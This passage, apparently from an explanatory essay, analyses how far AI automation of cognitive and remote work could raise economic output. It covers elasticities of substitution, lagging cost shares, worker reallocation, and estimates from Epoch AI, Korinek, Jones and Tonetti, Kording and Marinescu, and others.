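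Chip production has grown since, and an AI system may need less computing than a brain does for the same work, but the world would still have to build far more hardware. Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work* considers a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in the amount of work of the kind people can do from home on a computer, and estimates that this could take tens of billions of digital workers, hundreds of times the 2023 capacity. The ceilings are the levels output would reach once the necessary hardware was built, however long that took.

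For much smaller improvements, economists often use a simpler rule called Hulten's theorem. When some tasks become slightly cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity (TFP, or output per unit of labor and capital combined) rises by roughly those tasks' share of total costs times the proportional fall in their cost. In a 2030 example from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does 12 percent of the work that labor used to do, labor accounts for 60 percent of all costs, and AI lowers the cost of each piece of work it does by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36 percent. The rule gives a TFP gain of about 3.2 percent (0.12 × 0.6 × 0.45), compared with 2.9 percent in the paper's exact solution with σ at 0.5.

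Hulten's rule omits the elasticity of substitution, σ, because it barely matters for small changes, but it matters a great deal for large ones. If the cost of a third of all work fell a thousandfold, extending the rule would give a tenfold rise in output, the same as with σ = 1. With σ = 0.5, output could rise by at most 50 percent if no workers moved from the automated tasks to others, and by at most 125 percent if they all did. People who scale up the measured benefits of today's AI in proportion are in effect assuming that σ equals 1.

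These ceilings also leave out investment, which matters in the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider. In that scenario, by 2030 AI does 30 percent of what was once labor's work, or 18 percent of the economy by cost, and makes that work about 2.2 times as productive. GDP ends up 32 percent above its path without AI. With 82 percent of costs lagging and σ at 0.5, the fixed-input formula gives a maximum gain of only 22 percent, however productive AI becomes. GDP exceeds that ceiling mainly because the country has 56 percent more capital than it would have had without AI, and partly because some workers have moved. Both formulas take the total stock of workers and equipment as given, so they limit only what automation and reallocation can do by themselves. Investment can raise GDP further, but it takes time.

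### Whether displaced workers can do the lagging work

The fixed-input formula assumes that nobody moves, and the reallocation formula assumes that everybody does and that newcomers are as good at the work as the people already doing it. Between these extremes, suppose that a share $r$ of the displaced inputs moves successfully. Lagging work then rises by the factor

$$1 + r\,\frac{1-f}{f}$$

and the total gain is the fixed-input gain multiplied by this factor. Newcomers who are half as productive as experienced workers count as half in $r$.

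Epoch AI works out a case of this kind. It assumes that 34 percent of work is remote, that σ is 0.5 in its pessimistic scenario, and that half of the displaced remote workers find other work. The fixed-input gain is 1/0.66, or 1.52. Lagging work rises by a factor of 1.26, so output reaches about 1.9 times its starting level, close to the doubling that Epoch AI reports. Without any movement the gain would have been 52 percent, and with complete movement it would have been 130 percent. (Epoch AI thinks a σ of 10 more likely, which would leave no ceiling at all.)

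US survey data from 2010 to 2019 provide some evidence on how readily people change their line of work. Korinek and colleagues found that, among unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found a job, 19 percent took one outside those occupations. The share was 28 percent for sales and office workers but only 10 percent for managers and professionals.

If $r$ is 19 percent, reallocation adds little when two thirds of costs lag, raising the gain at σ = 0.5 from 1.5-fold to 1.64-fold. It adds much more when only a tenth of costs lag, because there are then nine displaced workers for every person already doing lagging work. In that case, reallocation raises the gain at σ = 0.5 from tenfold to 27-fold, still far below a hundredfold.

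But 19 percent is probably too low for the long run. Most of these people found another cognitive job because such jobs existed, and more of them would have looked elsewhere if AI had taken those jobs. In the short run, moving may be harder than the figure suggests. Korinek and colleagues expect more difficulty when much of an occupation is searching at once for jobs that other employers have not yet created. Their extreme scenario assumes that people who search outside their own field are at a much greater disadvantage than the survey data show. Its results imply that roughly six in ten of the cognitive jobs lost by 2030 lead to unemployment and four in ten to work in other occupations, even though wages in those occupations are 34 percent higher than they would have been without AI.

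AI also frees fewer people when it assists workers instead of replacing them. Assisted work becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it. Korinek and colleagues calculate that at σ = 0.5, about half of the labor saved goes into doing more of the same task, leaving only the other half for lagging work. But AI that helps an electrician find a fault faster directly increases how much lagging work gets done. Once machine work is plentiful, a tool that makes people 20 percent more productive at all the lagging tasks raises output by 20 percent without anyone changing jobs.

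How well newcomers do depends on the task. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, caring for a patient with dementia, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. An accountant could learn to wire a house in a few years, but adding accountants to a professional football team would not improve it because, as Kremer argued, more workers cannot always make up for lower quality. People would also have to move into all the lagging tasks in the right proportions, since any task that newcomers could not enter would become the next bottleneck.

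Equipment raises a similar difficulty. In the cognitive-work case of Jones and Tonetti, half of the two thirds of GDP that lags is income from capital, such as buildings, trucks and machine tools. The reallocation formula implicitly assumes that a displaced office worker can add to the work of a truck as well as to the work of a truck driver. If the displaced workers instead only double the number of people in the remaining jobs, while the stock of equipment stays the same, the gain falls from 78 to 48 percent at σ = 0.3 and from 125 to 100 percent at σ = 0.5. The newcomers would be short of vehicles and tools until firms built more.

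## Measuring how much work would be left to people

The lagging share $f$ affects the calculated gain more than any other number, but nobody has measured it directly. That would require knowing which work AI will eventually take over and what the remaining work costs today. Economists use stand-ins, such as the jobs people can do from home or the occupations that consist mostly of cognitive work. Estimates of $f$ range from 30 to 75 percent, depending on the stand-in and on how economists treat buildings and equipment.

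### Why a count of tasks misleads

The formulas use shares of spending because a task's share indicates how much output would change with a little more or less of that task. A cost-conscious hospital buys each kind of work until the last dollar spent on it adds as much as the last dollar spent on anything else. If surgery takes 30 percent of the budget and scheduling takes 1 percent, then 10 percent more surgery raises the hospital's output by about 3 percent, and 10 percent more scheduling raises it by about 0.1 percent. A count of tasks would give surgery and scheduling equal weight. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the work, since a patient's paperwork could be one task or fifteen.

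The share of tasks that people do can be very different from the share of costs that goes to paying them. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and label the years in which machines did them. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Capital's share of income rose much less, from 35 to 42 percent, so people still earned 58 percent of income for doing the remaining 19 percent of tasks.

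If machines could now do unlimited amounts of everything they already do, the fixed-input formula would give a 1.7-fold rise in output at σ = 0.5, using the correct figure of 58 percent. Using 19 percent instead would give a 5.3-fold rise. Jones and Tonetti warn that ChatGPT's labels are the weakest part of their results and that the numbers may change, but the labels would have to be very wrong to eliminate a difference that large.

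### Drawing the line by occupation

The best-known estimate of how much work can be done from home dates from the start of the pandemic. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) used government surveys of what each occupation involves, and ruled out any occupation that, for example, requires daily outdoor work or relies heavily on operating vehicles or equipment. That left 37 percent of US jobs, which pay 46 percent of wages. Dingel and Neiman call this an upper bound, because they ignored many features that make working from home difficult without clearly preventing it. When they rated the occupations by their own judgment instead, they got 32 percent of jobs and 42 percent of wages. The two methods sometimes disagreed. For example, the survey rules classified mail clerks as able to work from home and fundraisers as unable to, while the personal ratings reversed both.

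Dingel and Neiman were studying lockdowns, but their work is also relevant to AI. A job that someone can do entirely through a screen doesn't require a body, so software could in principle do it.

Korinek and colleagues define cognitive work more broadly, to include management, professional, sales and office occupations. These occupations employ 62 percent of US workers, and they use the same figure as the cognitive share of labor costs. Since labor earns 60 percent of all income in their model, cognitive work accounts for 37 percent of spending, and $f$, the remaining share, is 63 percent.

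Cognitive jobs pay better than average, so their share of workers understates their share of costs. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) tabulate employment and pay by occupation from a 2023 survey of employers. In their figures, the occupations that Korinek and colleagues call cognitive account for 56 percent of jobs and 70 percent of pay. That would put cognitive work at 42 percent of all spending.

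Teachers and health professionals account for much of the disagreement. Dingel and Neiman's survey rules classify 98 percent of teaching jobs as possible from home, but only 5 percent of health practitioners' jobs. Korinek and colleagues count both groups as cognitive, while Kording and Marinescu treat classroom teaching and surgery as physical. The two groups together earn 15 percent of US pay, so switching them between cognitive and physical changes $f$ by about 9 percentage points.

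The table converts these lines into lagging shares, again with labor at 60 percent of income. The fourth column treats all buildings and equipment as lagging. The last column assumes that each group of workers uses equipment in proportion to its pay, and that this equipment stops being a constraint when AI takes over the group's work.

| Work that AI takes over | Share of jobs | Share of pay | $f$ if all capital lags | $f$ if capital goes with its workers |
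|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman, survey rules | 37% | 46% | 72% | 54% |
| Dingel and Neiman, own ratings | 32% | 42% | 75% | 58% |
| Cognitive occupations in Korinek and colleagues | 56% | 70% | 58% | 30% |
| The same, without teachers and health practitioners | 44% | 54% | 67% | 46% |

At σ = 0.5 and with nobody changing jobs, these shares allow output to rise by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. If all workers and equipment could move into the lagging tasks, the range would be 1.8 to 11. The treatment of capital matters at least as much as the choice of occupations, though it gets far less attention. An office and its desks become spare when AI takes over the work done there, but people would still need homes, factories, trucks and power lines, so the fourth column is probably closer to the truth. No row has a lagging share close to the one tenth on which the hundredfold gain is based.

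Sorting whole occupations also hides the mix of tasks within them. Nurses, for example, write up notes, and office managers show visitors around. Dingel and Neiman cite an online survey from April 2020 in which people worked more than 60 percent of their hours at home, well above the 37 percent of jobs that people could do entirely from home. People who can work from home may also be more likely to answer online surveys. Sorting by task avoids the problem of mixed occupations, and Epoch AI puts the remote share of tasks at 34 percent. But the result is still a count unless someone attaches costs to it.

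Even a correct average can mislead about a particular job. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, points out that two occupations with the same average exposure to AI can differ greatly if AI affects a few tasks in one and a little of everything in the other. The order of tasks also matters. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, the economist Philip Trammell argues that automation has little effect until it covers most of the tasks in a sequence.

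All of these estimates describe the United States. When Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries, they found that people could do more than 40 percent of jobs from home in Sweden and Britain, but fewer than 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey. They assumed that each occupation involves the same activities everywhere, which probably overstates the share of jobs that people in poorer countries could do from home. The 30 percent growth test uses world output, for which the lagging share should therefore be higher than the American figures suggest.

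### Kording and Marinescu's physical and intelligence sectors

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labor economist, sort work by whether it requires physical presence. In their terms, the physical sector changes the world and the intelligence sector makes those changes less wasteful. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely smart brain, who would still miss balls that were too fast or too far away. Arguing a case in court takes a lot of thought, but it counts as physical because the lawyer has to be there.

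In their model, output $Y$ combines physical production $P$ and intelligence production $I$:

$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $\tau$ is the weight on physical production. Each sector has its own workers and its own capital:

$$P = \left[\alpha_P K_P^{\rho_P} + (1-\alpha_P)L_P^{\rho_P}\right]^{1/\rho_P}, \qquad I = \left[\alpha_I^{1-\rho_I} K_I^{\rho_I} + (1-\alpha_I)^{1-\rho_I} L_I^{\rho_I}\right]^{\theta/\rho_I}$$

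Here $K_P$ is physical equipment, $K_I$ is AI, and $L_P$ and $L_I$ are the physical and intelligence workforces. The weight $\alpha_P$ reflects the importance of equipment in physical work, while $\alpha_I$ is the fraction of intelligence tasks that AI does. If $\theta$ is below 1, doubling the inputs to intelligence less than doubles its output. The baseline value of $\theta$ is 0.94.

Nobody had measured how easily intelligence can substitute for physical production, so Kording and Marinescu borrowed a σ of 0.6 from estimates for capital and labor in US manufacturing. They reasoned that capital resembles the physical input and labor resembles the intelligent one. They also used 0.6 within the physical sector, but assumed much easier substitution within the intelligence sector, with a σ of 2.2.

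Automation then works through the model as follows.

1. AI takes over more of the intelligence tasks, so $\alpha_I$ rises. Fewer tasks there still need people, and an extra worker in that sector becomes less useful.
2. Workers move to the physical sector until both sectors pay the same wage. The model assumes that moving costs nothing and that all workers are alike.
3. Once AI does every intelligence task, everyone works in the physical sector, and $I$ depends only on the amount of AI.
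4. AI goes on growing. As in the fixed-input formula, the term $I^{\rho}$ shrinks toward zero, and output approaches $\tau^{1/\rho}P$. With the number of workers and the amount of equipment fixed, $P$ is fixed too, and output levels off.

The next table puts numbers on the last step, using their baseline settings. It begins when AI already does all the intelligence tasks.

| Amount of AI | Output | Physical sector's share of spending |
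|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 1.0 | 46% |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 78% |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 3.1 | 98% |
| Unlimited | 3.2 | 100% |

In the fastest scenario, AI would double every six months and grow a thousandfold in five years. More than three quarters of the gain in output would come in the first half of that period. Doubling the physical equipment, by contrast, would raise the ceiling on output by about half.

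Wages can rise or fall as automation spreads. More intelligence makes physical workers more productive, but displaced workers crowd into physical jobs and have to share the same equipment. In the baseline, wages rise at first and then fall if the amount of AI stays fixed. If the amount doubles every six months, wages keep rising and then level off.

The model explains why output would level off, but it does not measure the lagging share. Kording and Marinescu chose a $\tau$ of 0.2 because it produces wages that rise and then fall. Over the range they test, from 0.1 to 0.35, the output ceiling changes by a factor of 6.5. As measures of physical employment, they report that about 30 percent of US workers need to use their feet or legs, 34 percent do not use a keyboard, and manual occupations account for 44 percent of jobs and 30 percent of earnings. But the manual category leaves out surgeons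 and teachers, whom their definition treats as physical. Adding all teachers and health practitioners would raise the physical share of earnings from 30 to 46 percent.

Holding physical production fixed is reasonable for a few years. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu write that the price of AI for a given task halves about every six months, while the price of the average industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. They add that US manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take about 26 months to complete.

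Readers of both articles objected that AI could design better robots and run them. If robots are limited more by intelligence than by hardware, cheap AI would let machines do much of the physical sector's work too. Kording and Marinescu allow for this in their paper. If robots took over some physical work, the model's equations would stay the same, but Kording and Marinescu would move the boundary between a "human domain", where high costs or regulation keep people in place, and a "machine domain".

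However, that change of labels would also change what the model describes. The physical sector includes equipment and materials, and a shortage of those could hold output down even if nobody worked there. Bayesian Investor expects most of the weak links after 2030 to be constraints of this kind, such as limits on energy. The ceiling therefore depends on the share of spending on inputs that cannot grow quickly, which is a separate quantity from the share spent on work left to people.

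### Judgment, law and preference

Some work at a screen may also stay with people. The reason matters, because different changes would release different tasks.

| Why a person does the task | Examples | What would hand it to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| It is physical | Rewiring a house, surgery | Capable robots that cost less than people |
| It is heavy in judgment | Choosing a research question, checking a design | AI whose judgment people have good reason to trust |
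| The law reserves it | Ruling on a court case | A change in the law |
| Customers prefer a person | Live music, professional sports | A change in taste |

A single task can belong in several rows. Surgery requires manual skill, judgment and a license, so a robot with perfect manual skill would remove only one of the obstacles to automating it.

More capable AI could do part of the work of setting goals, but not all of it. Jones notes that people still decide which hypothesis to test. AI can propose hypotheses, and may come to propose better ones than people do, but a customer still has to say what she wants. Tests of AI leave much of this work uncounted. In late 2025, the Windfall Trust newsletter compared two such tests. On one, AI agents completed fewer than 2.5 percent of real freelance projects, which often came with vague instructions. On the other, graders preferred the best model's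 work to a professional's in 47 percent of cases, but the tasks came with detailed specifications. Both scores are out of date as measures of what AI can do, and the tests also differed in other ways. Still, part of the gap is probably due to the work people had already done in writing the specifications. An estimate of $f$ based on well-specified tasks would leave that work out.

People need to check results only while they are better at checking than AI, or have no other way to know that they can rely on it. Unlike setting goals, checking grows with the volume of machine work. If every 20 hours' worth of AI work needs an hour of human checking, the economy can use only 20 hours' worth for each hour people spend checking, however cheap AI becomes. Machine work would then never be close to unlimited, and the ceilings calculated earlier would be too high. Checking only a sample, or having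 one AI system check another, would loosen the limit.

The need for a responsible person depends less on what AI can do, since the point is to have someone who can lose a license or pay damages. How much labor this takes depends on what the rule requires. An engineer who only has to sign designs could approve hundreds a day, but one who must also read them could approve only a handful. A law requiring human approval could therefore leave people with a negligible amount of work or create a serious bottleneck.

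Negotiation is harder to classify. AI could work out the terms of most deals, but the other side may want to meet a person with the authority to commit the company. That preference could fade if both sides got used to negotiating through AI. The preference for human performers looks more durable. Jones observes that chess is more popular than ever even though a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top player. In chess, as in Baumol's horn quintet, the human effort is the product, so better machines do not replace it.

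Bayesian Investor accepts that people may still be needed to play sports and care for dementia patients, but argues that industrial expansion requires neither. That is true of factories, but GDP also includes sports and nursing care, so measured growth will slow if people spend a growing share of their income on them. Such tasks should therefore count towards $f$ in estimates of GDP but not in estimates of industrial capacity.

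### The hours a task takes today

Spending data reflect how long people now take to do their work, which is often far longer than the work requires. Employers have little reason to save an hour of someone's time when the rest of the process costs much more, but they will have a strong reason once that hour is the expensive part.

A building inspector might visit two houses a day and spend the rest of her time driving, taking measurements and writing reports. If AI plans her route and writes the reports, she might visit four. If the owners also film their houses beforehand and AI marks the places worth looking at, she might visit eight. The same number of inspectors could then inspect four times as many houses.

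The formulas represent this as a rise in $H$, the amount of lagging work, so halving the time each piece of lagging work takes would double the ceiling. Korinek and colleagues include such savings for cognitive workers assisted by AI but assume none for electricians, care workers and others outside the cognitive occupations, so they may understate how much lagging work people could do.

Some tasks will still take people almost as many hours as they do now. A kindergarten teacher has to be present all day, and Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that American school districts did significantly worse when they taught remotely during the pandemic. Other tasks might take more time than they do now. EIG suggests that the tasks left to people may determine the quality of the whole service, so firms might choose to spend more time on them. Checking AI's work could also become a large occupation,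 though it accounts for little of today's spending.

### How a small share comes to dominate

Suppose an insurer spends $100 on settling a claim for storm damage, with $90 going to desk work and $10 to sending someone to look at the roof. AI then cuts the cost of the desk work a hundredfold, to 90 cents, while the visit still costs $10. Settling the claim now costs $10.90, and the visit's share of that cost has risen from 10 percent to 92 percent, although the inspector does the same work for the same pay. Halving the cost of the desk work would now save 45 cents, compared with $45 before.

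The insurer needs one visit for every claim, so σ is zero in this example. If σ were 0.5, the insurer would do more desk work as it became cheaper, and the visit's share would rise to 53 percent instead of 92 percent. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, and labor's share of income eventually reaches 100 percent.

An estimate of the lagging share therefore needs a date. Suppose lagging tasks start at 10 percent of costs, σ is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs. By the time AI has increased the automated work tenfold, output has risen 5.3-fold and the lagging share has reached 53 percent. An economist who measured the share at that point would calculate that output could rise by a further factor of 1.9. This agrees with the original estimate of a tenfold gain, since 5.3 times 1.9 is about ten. As AI spreads, updated estimates of $f$ should therefore rise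 and the remaining gain should shrink, even if AI takes over exactly the tasks it was expected to.

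## Estimating how well automated work can replace lagging work

No economist has directly measured σ between cognitive and physical work. Measuring it would require good records of what each kind of work cost during a period when one became far more plentiful than the other, and no country has had such a period. Some recent models therefore rely on assumptions about σ. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats the physical actions of machines and the cognitive work of directing them as complements. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, allows only values of σ below 1 because its builders wanted to study bottlenecks.

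Economists who want evidence on σ use the elasticity between another pair of inputs as a stand-in. Published averages for these stand-ins run from below 0.2 to about 4, and a disputed fit to pandemic data gives 12.9. Much of the disagreement about σ is over which stand-in most resembles AI.

### How economists estimate an elasticity

The usual method compares relative prices with relative quantities. For skilled workers (usually those with a college education) and unskilled workers, the CES formula implies

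$$\ln\frac{w_S}{w_U} = c + \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\ln\frac{a}{b} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\ln\frac{L_S}{L_U}$$

where $w_S$ and $w_U$ are the two groups' wages, $L_S$ and $L_U$ are their numbers, $a$ and $b$ are how productive technology makes each group, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose the number of skilled workers doubles relative to the unskilled while technology stays the same. If their relative wage falls by 29 percent, σ is 2. If it falls by only 16 percent, σ is 4.

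In practice technology changes, and nobody observes $a/b$. If new technology was raising the demand for graduates in the same years, their wages would have fallen less, and an economist who ignored this would overestimate σ. The method also yields $1/\sigma$ rather than σ, so when the slope is close to zero, a small error in it produces a very large error in σ. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, collected 729 published estimates of σ for these two groups, which ranged from −437 to 1,000.

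### Capital and labor

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates of this elasticity from 77 studies and arrived at a range of 0.45 to 0.87. They found that the estimates differed mainly because of different assumptions about how technology had changed, which is the problem of the unobserved $a/b$.

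Gechert, Havranek and colleagues found a lower figure in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, using 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The published estimates averaged 0.9, but the average fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias (the tendency of researchers and journals to favor significant or expected results), for comparisons between countries, and for studies that left out how firms choose their amount of capital.

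Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, and give two reasons. One is that the elasticity between capital and labor should be an upper bound on σ. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that machines already do, and also give machines some tasks that people used to do. Measured substitution between capital and labor includes both responses, while σ includes only the first. For the capital-labor elasticity, Jones and Tonetti cite the average of 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues, along with recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval.

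Their other reason is that information technology's share of income in American private business has fallen, although businesses now have far more computing power. The share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This fits a σ below 1, which implies that an input's share falls as the input gets cheaper.

But computers' share of income fell much less than a σ of 0.3 predicts. If the price of computing dropped a hundredfold relative to other inputs over that period, the share should have shrunk about 25-fold, to less than 0.2 percent. The actual decline, from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, would imply a σ of about 0.9. Jones and Tonetti can account for the difference, because in their model computers kept taking over new tasks, and each new task added to what firms spent on them. The computer record is therefore good evidence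 that σ is below 1, but weak evidence that it is as low as 0.3.

The choice between the two elasticities depends on whether people are expected to keep doing the lagging tasks. If they are, which is the assumption behind the ceilings, the lower figure is the right one. If AI and robots go on taking over tasks, the higher figure better describes the economy as a whole. The choice can make a large difference to a forecast. According to Bayesian Investor, Jones's forecast of slow growth comes almost entirely from his low elasticity, and hardly at all from his assumption that machines take over about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

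At the other extreme, some models treat automation as a perfect substitute for labor, which means an infinite elasticity of substitution. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) includes this case and finds that it requires an elasticity far above existing estimates.

The larger difficulty with this stand-in is that the division between capital and labor differs from the division between automated and lagging work. Labor includes both accountants and plumbers, and capital includes both servers and vans. A single figure also hides differences between occupations. Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2021), in *Occupational exposure to capital-embodied technical change*, estimated the elasticity between workers and their equipment separately for each occupation, and found that differences in this elasticity were a main reason better equipment affected occupations so differently.

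### Workers in different occupations

Estimates of how easily firms substitute between groups of workers are closer to the question. In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, Humlum (2021) used Danish records from 1995 to 2015 that link workers, firms and purchases of industrial robots, and divided the staff of manufacturing firms into production workers such as welders, tech workers such as engineers and skilled technicians, and everyone else. Humlum estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5 between these groups, based on how firms changed their mix of staff as relative wages changed. An elasticity this low means that the work of engineers and the work of welders are complements within a factory.

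This estimate is probably the best stand-in, since it compares work done largely by thinking with work done largely by hand. But it comes from manufacturing in one small country and covers only substitution inside a firm. Firms that bought robots raised their output by 20 percent and cut their spending on production workers by 20 percent. Some of that extra output replaced other manufacturers' sales, because customers switch easily between makers of similar goods (Humlum assumes an elasticity of 4 between them). Substitution across a whole economy includes customers switching between firms as well as substitution inside firms, so it can be higher than 0.5.

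Optimists prefer to use the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor (σ) as a proxy, reasoning that remote work mostly uses the brain and that college-educated people do most of it. Economists commonly set this elasticity at 1.5, but correcting for bias can change the estimate substantially. In a 2021 paper, Havranek and colleagues started from an average estimate of 1.9. They argued that researchers had held back low and insignificant estimates of σ, and that errors in the data on wages and worker numbers had pushed the measured $1/\sigma$ toward zero, which makes σ look too high. After correcting for both, they estimated σ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States.

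Three years later the same four economists, working on largely the same literature, found strong substitutes instead of complements. In *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024) they still found both biases, but in the estimates of $1/\sigma$. Researchers had favored large values of $1/\sigma$, which correspond to small values of σ, and this bias outweighed the one from measurement errors. The corrected average of σ was 4, with a lower bound of 2. The later result went through peer review and deserves more weight, but it would be unwise to rest a forecast on it.

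Even if measured perfectly, the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers should overstate σ for AI, because it measures substitution between groups of people rather than groups of tasks. Skilled workers can replace unskilled ones partly because they can do the same jobs. An unemployed lawyer can drive a delivery van, but an AI system that can do only cognitive work cannot. Education is also a rough guide to which work lags, since surgeons are highly educated but do partly physical work, while many call-center workers are less educated but do cognitive work.

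### Inputs from different industries

Much lower figures come from what industries buy from one another. Atalay (2017), in *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?*, used annual American data from 1997 to 2013 on each industry's purchases and the prices it paid. In a CES model, the change in an input's share of an industry's spending on materials follows a simple rule:

$$\Delta \ln(\text{share}) = (1-\sigma)\,\Delta \ln(\text{relative price})$$

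If steel becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to a carmaker's other inputs, and its share of the carmaker's spending rises by about 9 percent, the carmaker is buying almost as much steel as before and σ is 0.1. Atalay's estimates of σ were consistently below 0.2.

These are changes from one year to the next, when a carmaker has the same factories and car designs. They also concern materials, which often go into a product in fixed amounts. The estimates are useful mainly as a reminder that production can be very rigid in the short run.

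### What each value would mean for output

The table applies these values to an economy in which remote work makes up 34 percent of costs, the share Epoch AI uses. It shows output as a multiple of its starting level when the amount of remote work rises 100-fold or 1,000-fold and nobody changes jobs.

| Stand-in | σ | 100 times as much remote work | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs from different industries (Atalay, upper end) | 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
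| Capital and labor (Gechert and colleagues) | 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Danish occupation groups (Humlum) | 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Capital and labor (Knoblach and colleagues, upper end) | 0.87 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Skilled and unskilled labor (usual assumption) | 1.5 | 11 | 67 |
| Skilled and unskilled labor (Havranek and colleagues, 2024) | 4 | 26 | 241 |

The exact elasticity of substitution matters little below about 0.5 but a great deal between 0.5 and 1.5. Moving from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the gain from 11 percent to 51 percent, a large increase by economists' usual standards but a very small one compared with the other rows of the table. The existing evidence can't settle where between 0.5 and 1.5 the elasticity falls, although most of the proxy estimates that compare inputs or tasks, rather than people with different schooling, are below 1.

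When σ is close to 1, the amount of work AI does also becomes important. If σ is 0.87, unlimited remote work would raise output to 16 times its starting level, but a thousandfold increase in remote work would raise it to only 5.2 times that level.

### The pandemic as an experiment

Epoch AI's study of remote work, by Matthew Barnett, is the main attempt to estimate σ for the work AI might take over. Barnett first had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves, by whether a person could do it remotely. Barnett checked a small random sample of the labels by hand. The model labeled 34 percent of tasks as remote, but in only 13 percent of occupations were all five of the most important tasks remote. This is far below the 37 percent of jobs that Dingel and Neiman thought people could do entirely from home. Barnett suggests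 that during the pandemic people accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person.

Barnett then used the pandemic as a natural experiment. In early 2020, about a third of American workers switched to remote work within a few weeks. If remote and in-person work were strong complements, Barnett reasoned, the sudden shortage of in-person work should have made output collapse. GDP did fall by about 9 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, but many economists had expected worse, and millions of people had stopped working altogether, which could explain much of the fall. Barnett fitted a CES production function to American data since 2008 and obtained a σ of 12.9. He warned readers not to trust the exact number, because the model was not robust and used one country's data, but he took the result as evidence that σ is well above 1.

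A simpler explanation for the data is that people took the same tasks home. When an accountant starts working from home, the figures show one more remote worker and one fewer in-person worker, while output stays about the same. Fitting a CES function to those figures will make remote work look like an excellent substitute for in-person work, but the accountant's move doesn't show that more accounting can make up for less bricklaying.

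Barnett acknowledges this possibility and argues that, if it is right, many more tasks must be possible remotely than people assumed, so AI could take over more of the economy and the effect would still be very large. This is partly true, but with σ at 0.5 and half the displaced workers moving to other jobs, remote work would have to account for 75 percent of costs for automating it to raise output tenfold. At 50 percent of costs, output would rise threefold.

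*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply published on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, raises two further problems with the pandemic data. The tasks that moved online were probably the easiest to move, so they are a poor guide to the tasks that did not. The US government also spent heavily to support the economy in 2020, which propped up output for reasons unrelated to substitution. Both problems would make σ look higher than it is. Barnett names another problem, that official statistics may have missed a decline in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

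### From a doubling to a three-hundredfold gain

Because σ is uncertain, Barnett calculated a low case with σ at 0.5 and a high case with σ at 10. In both cases, remote work starts at 34 percent of the total and grows 100- to 1,000-fold, and half the displaced workers move to in-person work.

In the low case, calculated earlier, output rises 1.9-fold. It would rise 1.5-fold if none of the displaced workers moved and 2.3-fold if all of them did.

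In the high case, Barnett reports a gain of more than tenfold, though the formula gives about 31-fold for a hundredfold increase in remote work and about 300-fold for a thousandfold one. With σ at 10, remote work replaces in-person work so well that output grows almost in proportion to the number of digital workers. Barnett thinks a tenfold expansion of the US economy is probable and a hundredfold one possible.

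The low case also depends on assumptions that could be changed. The 34 percent is a share of tasks rather than of costs, as the reply points out, and using Dingel and Neiman's 46 percent of wages instead would raise the gain without movement from 1.5 to 1.85. But Barnett's formula includes only workers. If labor receives 60 percent of income, and buildings and equipment lag, 34 percent of labor is only 20 percent of all costs and the gain falls to 1.26. Making both changes gives about 1.4.

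The assumption that half the displaced workers move may also be optimistic. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, mapped 306 occupations by the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they need, and found that workers move less readily between occupations that are further apart. AI tends to affect occupations that are close together on this map. For example, a displaced bookkeeper could easily retrain as a payroll clerk, but AI would be taking over that job too.

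Barnett calls a σ of 0.5 a pessimistic lower bound because it is a common estimate for substitution between food and other goods, the hardest case he could think of. Someone who is starving cannot replace food with a refrigerator. The reply traces the figure to a paper on inflation policy in developing countries, where values between 0.34 and 0.6 were guesses for people living close to subsistence. It argues that estimates for production, including Atalay's, are often much lower. The reply is right that σ can be lower than 0.5, but the effect is small compared with the gap between the low and high cases. If half the displaced workers move, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the gain from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold.

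### How a high elasticity can collapse

The reply's most important objection would apply even if Barnett had measured σ perfectly. The estimate would still be a local elasticity, which describes how an economy responds to a small change from its current state. Using it for a thousandfold change assumes that it stays constant, and the reply constructs an economy in which it does not.

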